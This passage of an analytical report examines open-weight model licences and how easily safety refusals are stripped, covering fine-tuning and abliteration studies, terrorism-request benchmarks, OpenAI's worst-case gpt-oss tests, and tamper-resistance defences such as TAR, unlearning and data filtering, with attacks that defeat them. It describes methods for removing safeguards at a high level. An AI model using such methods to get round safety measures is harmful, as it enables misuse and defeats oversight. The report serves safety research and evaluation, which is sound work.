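Xu and colleagues also studied PyPI, the main public collection of Python software packages. They scored licences from 0 (fully permissive) to 1 (strict) and followed packages that depend on strictly licensed ones. The average score fell from 1 to 0.53 after one step of dependency and 0.42 after two, then mostly levelled off. This suggests that rules can survive in an open system. The comparison with AI models is rough, because the score differs from the measure used for them and a package usually refers to another package rather than being an altered copy of it.

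A hosting site could require more licensing information. In a simulation, Xu and colleagues tested a rule that made models inherit their parent models' licences. Enforcing it on fewer than half of the unlabelled models did not change the horizon, because many chains had no known licence to inherit. Requiring unlabelled models to declare a licence instead raised the horizon to an average of 19.8 steps when the rule was enforced on 75% of them.

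Xu and colleagues emphasise that a legal duty does not end merely because evidence of it fades. If the developer has a copyright in the weights, its conditions may still apply to a tenth-generation copy with no licence file. If the developer has only a contract, a person who downloads that copy probably never took on the duty. In both cases, missing licence information makes it harder for honest users to follow the rules and gives dishonest ones an excuse.

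### Why many companies comply anyway

Klyman expects private companies to comply with most use policies because of the legal risk. A large company has money to lose, and its lawyers may prefer to avoid even a lawsuit they would probably win. The law firm Cooley treats the licence as the first legal issue for many businesses that adopt an open-weight model, and in *Unlocking the Weights* it advises them to check the licensing history of any model that someone else has modified. A company that does so might well discover a restriction that an intermediary had removed.

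Developers of closed models can also reward compliance. Many promise to cover a customer's legal costs if the model's output infringes copyright, but typically only if the customer uses the built-in filters, as Reed Smith's *Who's liable if your AI model generates infringing content?* points out. Open-weight licences usually disclaim all liability, so they don't give users this reason to keep the filters on.

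Licence terms can influence people even when nobody enforces them. Klyman notes that most users don't want to produce forbidden content, and that a policy can still encourage responsible use. Henderson and Lemley cite research by Tess Wilkinson-Ryan which found that people feel they should keep a contract even if the law would not enforce it. Developers also copy one another's licences. More than 3,000 models on Hugging Face used the Llama 2 licence by 2024, so Meta's list of forbidden uses reached far beyond its own models.

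This kind of compliance can reduce harms that grow with the number of violators, such as careless medical advice from a company's chatbot. It offers little protection against someone planning a serious attack, who already risks prison and is unlikely to worry about breach of contract. Klyman also doubts that use policies do much to change how the average individual user behaves.

The people most likely to obey the terms may include researchers whom developers should want to exempt. Llama 3.2's licence forbids users to circumvent or remove its safety measures, with no exception for good-faith research. Henderson and Lemley warn that such terms discourage researchers from testing how easily safeguards can be removed, but do nothing to stop people who remove them to cause harm.

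## How fine-tuning removes safeguards and what it costs

A licence can forbid people to remove a model's safety measures, but few technical obstacles prevent it. Since 2023, researchers have removed the refusals from one model after another, once for less than a dollar. How much a model then helps an attacker depends on its knowledge, and most removal experiments don't measure that.

### Why refusals are easy to undo

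A language model gets most of its knowledge from the first stage of training. If the text it learns from includes a lot of chemistry, the model learns about poisons as well as medicines. Refusal training comes later, uses far less data and mostly leaves that knowledge in place.

Someone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals in two main ways. One is to fine-tune the model on examples of compliance, after which it also complies with requests that were not in the examples. The other is abliteration, which edits the weights to suppress identifiable patterns in the model's internal activity that its refusals largely depend on. Abliteration requires no further training and usually takes less computing power than fine-tuning.

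Both methods change which requests the model refuses. A holder with more money and expertise can also train the model to be better at a dangerous task.

### Ten examples and twenty cents

Qi, Zeng and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment, reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned a small version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune on OpenAI's servers. They tested the models on 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that the two companies prohibited. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the share of answers that received a 5.

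| Model | Fine-tuning examples | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Llama 2 | 10 harmful | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Llama 2 | 100 harmful | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Harmless, general instructions | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Llama 2 | Harmless, general instructions | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 | Harmless, questions about images | 0% | 18.8% |

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. The model then complied with harmful requests that were not among the examples, so it had not just memorised the answers. The researchers concluded that refusal training made only fairly superficial changes to these models.

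The last three rows of the table show that fine-tuning can weaken safeguards even when nobody intends it to. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models on popular collections of ordinary questions and answers, of the kind a company might use to make a model more helpful, and the models became much more likely to comply with harmful requests. One possible reason is that a model partly forgets its earlier training when it learns something new. Another is that training a model to be helpful works against training it to refuse.

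Fine-tuning on harmless data raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8%. Mixing examples of refusals into the data lowered the rate only to around 20%. A company that fine-tunes a model to tutor high-school students may trust the original developer's safeguards and never test whether they survived.

These percentages describe two models from 2023 and may not hold for current ones. Accidental loss of safeguards also creates a risk outside the company that causes it. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that a well-meaning developer may publish the weakened model or offer it as a service. A malicious user can then exploit it without removing any safeguards.

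### Tests in 2026

By 2026, removing safeguards no longer required any training data or much knowledge of AI. In May, the Financial Times used publicly available software to remove them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The model then answered questions about poisons that the original had refused to answer. In tests the newspaper ran with the AI security company Alice, an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack in a crowded room, wrote code to steal credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse, according to the newspaper's article as carried by The Irish Times, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026).

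The article is good evidence that safeguards can be removed quickly, but weaker evidence of how altered models usually behave, because it describes striking answers but gives no figures for how often they occur. Alice, which has a commercial interest in the subject, also altered six families of models and compared their answers with those of the originals. Google replied that abliteration is a known challenge for all open models and that it tests its own models rigorously before release.

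Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, published a larger study in October 2026. The group sent each of more than 130 models 627 requests that a terrorist might make. It scored each model out of 100 for how consistently the model refused, giving more weight to the most serious subjects. A model failed if it scored below 90 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject.

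Of the 134 ranked models, 81 failed, including all 13 abliterated ones. Another 51 gave some useful advice, according to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026). LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that the other two, both from Anthropic, passed outright.

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 with its safeguards and about 3 after abliteration, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. When the researchers said they were terrorists and asked for help with a vehicle attack, the original model refused and the altered version gave them an 18-point list. Falcon3-7B, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, scored 99 with its safeguards, but an abliterated version suggested 12 tactics for setting up a fake charity to fund terrorism. A high score therefore shows how well a model refuses as released,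 but not how hard its safeguards are to remove.

The study also found that refusals are weak even before anyone removes them. Users who said they were terrorists got a usable answer just under 2% of the time, compared with 16.9% for users who said, without proof, that they were safety researchers. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, said that such a model "has not been made safe." Someone with only a few questions may therefore be able to get answers by lying. Abliteration makes compliance much more reliable. In the organisation's pilot study in July, two abliterated models complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

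Tech Against Terrorism acknowledges that its score measures whether a model supplies the requested material, not whether anyone could use it. A detailed but useless answer can lower the score as much as a correct one. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and its 18 points may have contained nothing that a web search would not find. The fall from 97 to 3 shows that the model almost stopped refusing, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the answers were.

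In the July pilot, the team made some attempt to measure this by comparing the models' answers with the results of equivalent web searches (Hadley, 2026, *Guardrails Under Test*). In chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive subjects, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond what the searches found. Nine gave technically accurate instructions that someone could act on. One such answer was enough for a model to be counted, so these figures don't show how often a model would be useful to an attacker.

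### Willingness and ability

Dombrowski and colleagues, who work at the research organisation FAR.AI, measured willingness and knowledge separately and then multiplied them:

effective dangerous capability = share of dangerous requests answered × accuracy on a knowledge test

A model that answers every question but gets none right would score zero on this measure, and so would an expert model that always refuses. The safety gap is the difference between the scores of the original model and the same model with its safeguards removed.

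The biology tests measured willingness with 283 open-ended questions about biological weapons, and knowledge with harmless multiple-choice questions on related science. The multiple-choice tests used the answer to which the model gave the highest probability, so a refusal could not hide its knowledge. The tests covered Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters and a range of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models.

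Removing the safeguards barely changed the knowledge scores, which is the most direct evidence that refusal training had left the knowledge in place. But most of the original Llama models answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous questions, while versions without the safeguards answered up to 95%.

The safety gap grew with model size because accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to 85% for the largest. If removing the safeguards raises the compliance rate from 5% to 95% in both models, the gap is 0.55 × 0.90, or about 0.50, for the smallest and 0.85 × 0.90, or about 0.77, for the largest.

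Even this understates the difference, because guessing on a four-choice test gives 25%. The smallest model got 40% of the way from that score to a perfect one, and the largest got 80%, so the largest model's gain over guessing was about twice as large.

A developer that tests only the released version would miss this, because with safeguards on, most of the Llama models scored below 0.05 regardless of size, and the largest looked about as safe as the smallest.

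The measure is still only a proxy. If a model does well on harmless biology questions but badly on dangerous ones, multiplying the two figures would exaggerate the risk. Multiple-choice questions also test little of what a person needs in a laboratory. The experiment covered only two families of models, both older than the models in use in late 2026.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and at least $1 million for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role and fine-tuned the model using OpenAI's own training methods.

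The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, with little or no loss of general ability. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology, with access to a web browser, and another to be as good as possible at hacking.

They compared these versions with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

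The biology results show why refusals and ability need separate tests. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on one set of questions about planning a biological attack, but only because it always refused to answer. After the extra training, it scored higher than human experts. However, it still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill.

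Overall, the biology version was no better than o3. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the others. In outside tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but not by much.

The hacking version improved very little. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so removing its refusals could not help. Extra training raised its score on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error. Without hints, no version could complete any of five simulated network attacks. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach, and training on hacking did not fix these.

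OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either field.

Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open-weight models the same training, which probably exaggerated how dangerous gpt-oss was compared with them. This strengthens their conclusion that the release added little risk. But their training sets were small and their scaffolds simple, so an attacker with better training sets and scaffolds might have made the model more capable.

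Later open-weight models have overtaken these results. When British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, with its safety training intact, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack. The strongest American models averaged 28.5. GLM-5.3, released a month later, came close to Anthropic's closed Mythos Preview at attacking Chrome. The tests are not directly comparable, but gpt-oss's failures are weak evidence of what a model with its safeguards removed could do now. Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open-weight models might reach the High level if progress continued.

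Hadley wrote in July 2026 that he knew of no major open-weight release for which the developer had published an attempt to remove its own safeguards. OpenAI's paper is an exception, and it reports that the attempt succeeded almost completely. The paper estimates the most harm an expert team could cause with the model, but it doesn't show how little money or skill it would take to remove the refusals, which Hadley also wants developers to find out.

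### Larger models and poorer answers

Altering a larger model costs more because it requires more computer memory. Hadley cites a 2023 experiment by Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish, who reduced the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter model to about 1% with one graphics card and less than $200. Dombrowski and colleagues used a server with eight high-end Nvidia chips, which could handle models of up to about 300 billion parameters. They could fine-tune only a compressed copy of the 405-billion-parameter Llama, and they could not abliterate the model at all.

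Other researchers have since removed refusals from Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, far too many for a hobbyist's computer. Hadley calls its size "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", because an organisation with enough hardware could remove the refusals from such a model and sell access to it. That seems right, although the seller would be easier to find than someone with a private copy.

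Removing safeguards can also make a model less accurate on harmless questions. Dombrowski and colleagues asked their models 100 harmless trivia questions and had another model grade the answers. The fine-tuned versions typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals, with smaller losses in larger models. The loss did not appear in the multiple-choice scores. Abliterated models answered the trivia about as well as the originals.

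A loss of quality could matter a great deal in practice, since one confident error can ruin a long technical project. But a developer can't count on that loss, because it depends on the method and who uses it. OpenAI's team removed refusals from gpt-oss with almost no loss. Hadley notes that stripped models can perform measurably worse and behave quite differently from the originals. Trivia is an easy test, so such changes might appear only in harder or longer tasks.

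### One alteration, many users

Most people who want a model with its safeguards removed don't have to make one, because others publish theirs. If someone spends $200 on removing a model's refusals and 10,000 people download the result, the cost is two cents per user. If a better safeguard made removal a thousand times more expensive, and one group paid the $200,000 and published its version, the cost would still be only $20 per user for the same number of downloads. A safeguard's effectiveness therefore depends mostly on how much the most motivated person is willing to pay to remove it, provided that person shares the result.

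People also publish stripped versions sooner than they used to. An abliterated version of a new model took more than 24 days on average to appear online in 2024, but under three days by 2026, according to Enter.co's *IA y terrorismo*, which summarises Tech Against Terrorism's findings. The creator of one removal tool told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

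Removing safeguards also takes less skill than it used to. Noam Schwartz, the chief executive of Alice, says the job once required a senior data scientist at a leading lab, but anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it. This can be true only of smaller models. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024.

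Other counts are higher because they include more kinds of alteration. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) traced how models on Hugging Face and similar sites derive from one another and identified more than 11,000 uncensored ones. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) examined 8,608 repositories on Hugging Face. Tech Against Terrorism reported that by late September 2026, more than 29,000 repositories there advertised a model as uncensored or without safeguards. Each study counted something different, so the figures don't form a trend. Advertising a model as uncensored also doesn't prove that removing its safeguards worked, and the same altered model can appear in several repositories, for example at different levels of compression.

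Download counts are an even poorer guide to harm. The creator of the removal tool said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. But one person or automated system may download a model many times, and many people who download one may never ask it for anything harmful.

Some users have good reasons to want fewer refusals. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) tested 34 models on legitimate military questions written by US Army and special forces veterans. One model refused 98.2% of the questions. Abliterating a military version of the smaller gpt-oss model raised the share it answered by 66.5 percentage points. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, whose investigators had needed a model that would not refuse, also argues that "abliterated" should not be equated with "harmful".

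There is little public evidence that terrorists use stripped models. Tech Against Terrorism found one clear case of extremist use, in which a self-described Nazi turned a stripped model into a chatbot and charged $14.88 for access, a price that refers to neo-Nazi number codes. The organisation also keeps a list of more than 30 plots and attacks in which AI served as an assistant, linked to over 70 deaths. The list covers AI tools in general, so it can't show how much stripped models contributed. The lack of known cases doesn't prove that such use is rare, because a model on a private computer sends no record to its developer. The evidence is stronger for ordinary cybercrime. According to *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, earlier research found that criminals were increasingly running malicious services on uncensored models.

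## Whether safeguards can be made to survive in the weights

Ordinary refusal training is easy to remove, so it restrains only holders who are willing to leave it in place. Researchers have tried to build safeguards that keep working even when the holder wants them gone. A holder could still defeat such a safeguard by changing the model enough, so the practical question is how difficult that would be.

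### Resistance as a cost

Tamper resistance is the effort it takes to undo a safeguard when one has the weights. It is a matter of degree, since Casper and colleagues expect enough fine-tuning to undo any safeguard. Most researchers measure it in training steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly after the model has processed a small batch of examples. Steps are easy to count, but an attacker also needs data, computers and skill. A broader definition is:

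tamper resistance = cost of the cheapest attack that succeeds

An attack succeeds only if the model then helps with the forbidden task and is still competent.

The 2026 essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* points out that the cost of removing a safeguard has an upper limit. Nobody would pay more than it costs to train an equally good model without one.

A safeguard's resistance is measured by the effort required for the easiest attack that defeats it. If it withstands 25 kinds of attack but fails against a 26th, its resistance is the effort the 26th requires. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares evaluating safeguards to rating a safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but it doesn't cover an hour-long attack or other tools.

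### Training against a simulated attacker

One approach is to train the model against simulated attacks before release. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for this called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). It starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. In each round, the developer simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for 64 steps on dangerous material, and measures how much the attacked version has learned. The developer then adjusts the original model so that the same attack would teach it less. Another part of the training preserves the model's ordinary abilities.

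The exact training goal made a big difference. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to maximize the attacker's errors, the errors jumped for a few steps and then the attack recovered. Training the model to be as uncertain as possible about what to write next once attacked worked better, and eventually held back the simulated attack at every step.

The researchers tested TAR on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. They used WMDP, a set of four-choice questions that test expert knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, on which guessing gets about 25% right. They attacked the model in up to 26 ways, usually with 500 steps of fine-tuning, and compared TAR with older methods such as RMU, which disrupts the model's internal processing of a subject.

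| Subject | Score with no defence | RMU, average after attacks | TAR, average after attacks | General knowledge, before and after adding TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Hacking | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

The attacks removed almost all of RMU's effect, whereas TAR kept the scores fairly close to what guessing would produce. But TAR lowered the model's general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points, which is a lot for a developer that competes on such scores. TAR did much less to protect refusals. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks worked 63.9% of the time on the TAR model and 72.5% on the ordinary one.

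### The same attack, run again

Qi and colleagues repeated three of the attacks on a released TAR model, using the original code and changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and one partly succeeded. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times. The best run matters most because an attacker needs only one to succeed, and for every attack it brought the biology score above 60%, close to the level before TAR.

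Other small changes also helped the attacker. Attacks worked more reliably with a widely used training program than with the one in the original study. TAR seemed to rely on making the first few steps of an attack unstable, so starting the attack more gently largely defeated it.

Even the format of the questions affected the scores. The first version of the TAR model scored about 25% on biology in the standard format, no better than random guessing. When Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in the model's usual chat format and let it answer freely, it scored above 45% without any fine-tuning. A second version did not have this weakness, but it was oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

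Averages can hide such failures. A later version of the TAR study included 28 attacks, 20 of which were fine-tuning on the same data with different settings. Two of the 28 used a kind of fine-tuning that needs less computing power, and they largely broke the safeguard. These two have little effect on the average, but an attacker would choose one of them.

Qi and colleagues found similar problems with RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's internal response to harmful requests towards random noise. They still think such methods may make attacks harder in some cases, but they object to broad claims of durability based on tests against a narrow set of attacks.

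### Training for longer

A developer builds its defence once, before release, but an attacker can decide afterwards how long to train the model. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) examines the consequences of this. It reviews 15 defences and finds two main strategies. Some defences try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Others let it learn but are designed to make its general abilities collapse at the same time, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

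They then tested six of the defences on four small open-weight models, fine-tuning each model for three passes through a set of 9,000 harmful examples. In all 72 runs with a defence, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. Harmfulness rose by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the smallest rise was only 0.022. At the highest training speed, the defences made almost no difference to Llama 3.1. The six defended versions finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and an undefended version finished at 0.528.

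One defence, VAA, did hold on one model, Zephyr, where harmfulness never rose above 0.069. But the defended Zephyr was much less capable to begin with, scoring 0.425 on general questions compared with 0.664 for the undefended version. Zloczower and colleagues also ran each combination only once and can't say whether VAA would survive a longer attack.

Attackers can also get past safeguards without fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used simpler, well-known techniques to raise the attack success rate against defended models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

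### Unlearning

Unlearning means removing knowledge from a finished model. If it worked fully, it would be better than refusal training because an attacker would have nothing to restore, but it is hard to tell whether a method has removed knowledge or only hidden it.

Qi and colleagues propose a useful check. If the knowledge is really gone, training on material that doesn't contain it should not bring it back. TAR and RepNoise both failed this check. Fine-tuning the TAR model on biology text outside the material it was meant to forget restored most of its score on the dangerous subject. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples restored much of its ability to answer harmful questions.

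Suppressing an answer does not stop later training from teaching it, and even a model that has never learned something may learn it quickly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, using facts about invented authors. They applied several unlearning methods to a model that had not been trained on the facts, then taught it other facts about the same authors. With RMU, a score for how much of the text the model could reproduce rose from 0.032 to 0.257. With another method, it rose from 0.112 to 0.326.

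Their alternative is meant to block that route. The developer first trains a throwaway copy on a sample of the forbidden material to find the parts of the network that change most, then adjusts those parts in the original so that later training has little effect on them. Li and colleagues report that this resists later training better than older unlearning methods do. However, when they switched off learning in the most sensitive 10% of one type of unit in each layer, the model still learned about three-quarters as much as before, so much of the learning evidently happened elsewhere. A harder test would use an attacker who knows about the adjusted parts and starts by trying to make them trainable again.

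### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can avoid the problem of safeguard removal by never teaching the model the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological threats. Their filter flagged any document that contained at least two suspicious terms. The stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. In the milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents in the final stage of training and kept those that seemed harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

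The filtered models showed no loss of ability outside biology. Their lack of biology knowledge was harder to measure, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used stricter versions of the test. The filtered models scored at about the level of guessing on a version that prevented them from comparing the possible answers.

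O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not improve their scores on the dangerous subject, a check that TAR and RepNoise had failed. The same training quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a subject. These results are good evidence that the knowledge was absent from the filtered models rather than suppressed.

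The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* puts the cost at only roughly $200. O'Brien and colleagues agree that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They think data is the bigger obstacle, because the creators of WMDP spent more than $200,000 on its questions and related datasets. But an attacker might need far less, since some of the training documents were ordinary biology papers. A single person could also publish a retrained model for everyone else to use.

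### Whether an ignorant model is slow to learn

In October 2026, Rosati, who had also led the work on RepNoise, challenged the explanation for this result with Carbo and colleagues in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They argue that a model's lack of knowledge doesn't determine how fast it learns, because the same model can be written down in different ways, and some of these versions learn faster.

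Suppose, for example, that a model's output is *a* × *b*, and each training step changes each number in proportion to its effect on the output. If *a* and *b* are both 1, the output is 1, and a step of small size *s* raises it by about 2*s*. If *a* is 4 and *b* is ¼, the output is still 1, but the same step raises it by about 16*s*. The two versions give the same output until someone trains them, and then the second's output changes about eight times as fast.

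Language models also contain pairs of weights that can be rescaled in this way. Rosati and colleagues rescaled the Deep Ignorance models, which takes very little computation, and then trained them for 293 steps on WMDP biology questions. In a real model, rescaling can slow learning as well as speed it up. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Model | Score on questions used in training | Score on other questions |
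|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original form | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, original form | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling eliminated the difference between the filtered and unfiltered models on the questions used in training. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the opposite direction, which removed none of its knowledge, made it slower to reach 60% on these questions than the original filtered model. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* was an artefact of how the models' weights happened to be scaled.

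These results do not fully support that conclusion. A model can do well on questions it has trained on partly by memorising them, so questions it has not trained on are a better test of knowledge. Rescaling closed only about 9 of the 15 points between the filtered and unfiltered models on those questions. The remaining six points could be a real effect of filtering or chance, since there were only three runs. An attacker could also rescale the unfiltered model to learn faster, so the fairest comparison is between the fastest version of each. An attack of 293 steps is also much shorter than one of 10,000. Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to these runs and this budget, and note that other training algorithms need their own analysis.

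They also prove mathematically, without relying on these runs, that no guarantee of slow relearning can rest only on how much information a model contains. For example, suppose a model multiplies its input, always +1 or −1, by a single weight, and the right answer always equals the input. If the weight is 0, every output is 0 and reveals nothing about the right answers. Yet one training step of the right size changes the weight to 1, which makes every answer correct.

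O'Brien and colleagues had already warned that other attacks would probably work better on their models than the ones they tried. Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering can be useful and can slow an attack, but they reject treating missing information as proof of resistance. Although the filtered models still start out without the knowledge, the 10,000-step figure is now much weaker evidence of how hard it would be for a skilled attacker to put it back.

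### What filtering can't leave out

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, and their filtered models did well when each question came with the summary of a paper that contained the answer. A filtered model that can search the web could find such papers by itself. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person could use the same search tool directly, so the model might add little. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a plan that draws on fifty technical papers, because a capable model might understand papers that a novice might not.

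Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using papers supplied to it. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both supplied the papers and fine-tuned the model.

Filtering seems to work best for precise technical knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it does little against toxic language or willingness to help with crimes, because a model needs no special facts for either. Casper and colleagues add that filtering has worked poorly for some narrow scientific topics and was ineffective in one attempt, on OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers rarely publish enough detail about their filters to explain these differences.

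General skills are even harder to keep out of a model. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it, and a model that writes good code already has most of that skill. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defensive security as an open problem. When Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, the model's score on hard security problems fell only modestly. A developer could remove more data, perhaps including much of the code, but programmers would then have little reason to use the model.

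Larger models may also infer facts filtered out of their training data from the harmless ones that remain. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering, so success with a 6.9-billion-parameter model may not carry over to one with trillions of parameters.

### Withheld modules and locked weights

A developer could also train a model in separable parts, so that dangerous knowledge collects in one module. The developer could then publish the rest and offer the complete model to vetted researchers on its own servers. This would be more flexible than filtering, because the developer would not have to give up the knowledge or train two models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest something similar for closed models, with the sensitive knowledge kept in a database that only requests from trusted users can reach.

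If the separation were perfect, the published part would resemble a filtered model and have the same weaknesses, because anyone holding the weights could supply the missing knowledge or train the model on it. An imperfect separation would leave some of the knowledge in the published part. Researchers could test for this by checking whether the published part relearns the subject faster than a model that never saw the dangerous data learns it.

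A different approach is to encrypt the weights so that the holder can't read or change them. Software encryption can't do this alone, because a computer has to decrypt the weights to use them, and whoever controls the computer can copy them then. A stronger version would decrypt the weights only inside a protected chip designed not to reveal them or run an altered copy. The holder could keep private data on their own premises, as Hugging Face needed to during its break-in, and the developer's refusal training would stay in place.

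A model whose weights are locked inside chips would not really be open-weight, because its users could not freely inspect or modify it. They would lose much of what supporters of open release value. The lock would also have to hold on every chip, because anyone who extracted the weights from one could publish a copy that others could run without the lock.

### What would show that a safeguard is durable

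In a convincing test, the developer would first make a specific claim, for example that three specialists with $100,000 and six months could not restore a model's knowledge of a certain subject without ruining its other abilities. Independent attackers would then get the weights, a full description of the safeguard and that budget. They would be free to fine-tune, rescale, use jailbreaks, supply documents or combine these methods. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* makes a similar case for wider tests, because people who run their own copy can manipulate prompts or the model's internal activity with fewer resources than they would need to retrain it.

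The test should report the cost of the cheapest successful attack over many attempts, not the average. Zloczower and colleagues recommend measuring harmfulness and general ability throughout the attack, and running the same attack on an undefended model. If the defended model needs 20,000 steps and the undefended one 19,000, the safeguard has added very little protection. If the attackers run out of money before they succeed, the test shows only that a successful attack costs more than their budget. No safeguard described here has passed a test like this, so none yet refutes the claim that developers cannot enforce their limits on other people's copies.

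Even a safeguard that passed would weaken with time, because computing gets cheaper. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* considers two rates. If only hardware improves, the cost of a given attack falls by a factor of about 1.4 a year. If algorithms also keep improving at their recent pace, it falls by a factor of about 4.2. To keep an attack above $10,000 for three years, it would have to cost this much today:

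- hardware only: $10,000 × 1.4³ ≈ $27,000
- hardware and algorithms: $10,000 × 4.2³ ≈ $740,000

The Deep Ignorance models withstood fine-tuning with about $200 of computing. Larger models cost more to fine-tune, so their safeguards might cost more to undo. If the cost rose in proportion to size, $200 for a model with 7 billion parameters would become $20,000 for one with 700 billion, still short of both targets. The cost could rise more slowly than that, because larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples. The essay's author knew of no published measurements of how resistance changes with size.

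A price of $10,000 might deter a curious amateur, but probably not a group that can afford to make and release a biological weapon. Against such a group, a safeguard in the weights mostly gives other defences more time.

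## Agents built on open models and the loss of human control

Most of the limits on an agent lie outside the model's weights, so even a safeguard that nobody could remove from the weights would not cover them. The operator sets the agent's goal, tools, budget, approval steps and stopping rule in the scaffold, and can change them without touching the weights.

These settings also affect how much harm an agent could do. Bengio and colleagues list three features of an agent's surroundings that influence the risk of losing control of it: how critical the systems around it are, what resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do, such as running code or making payments. For example, an agent with access to cloud computers might be able to start copies of itself, while a customer-service chatbot could not.

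### A purchasing agent that must ask first

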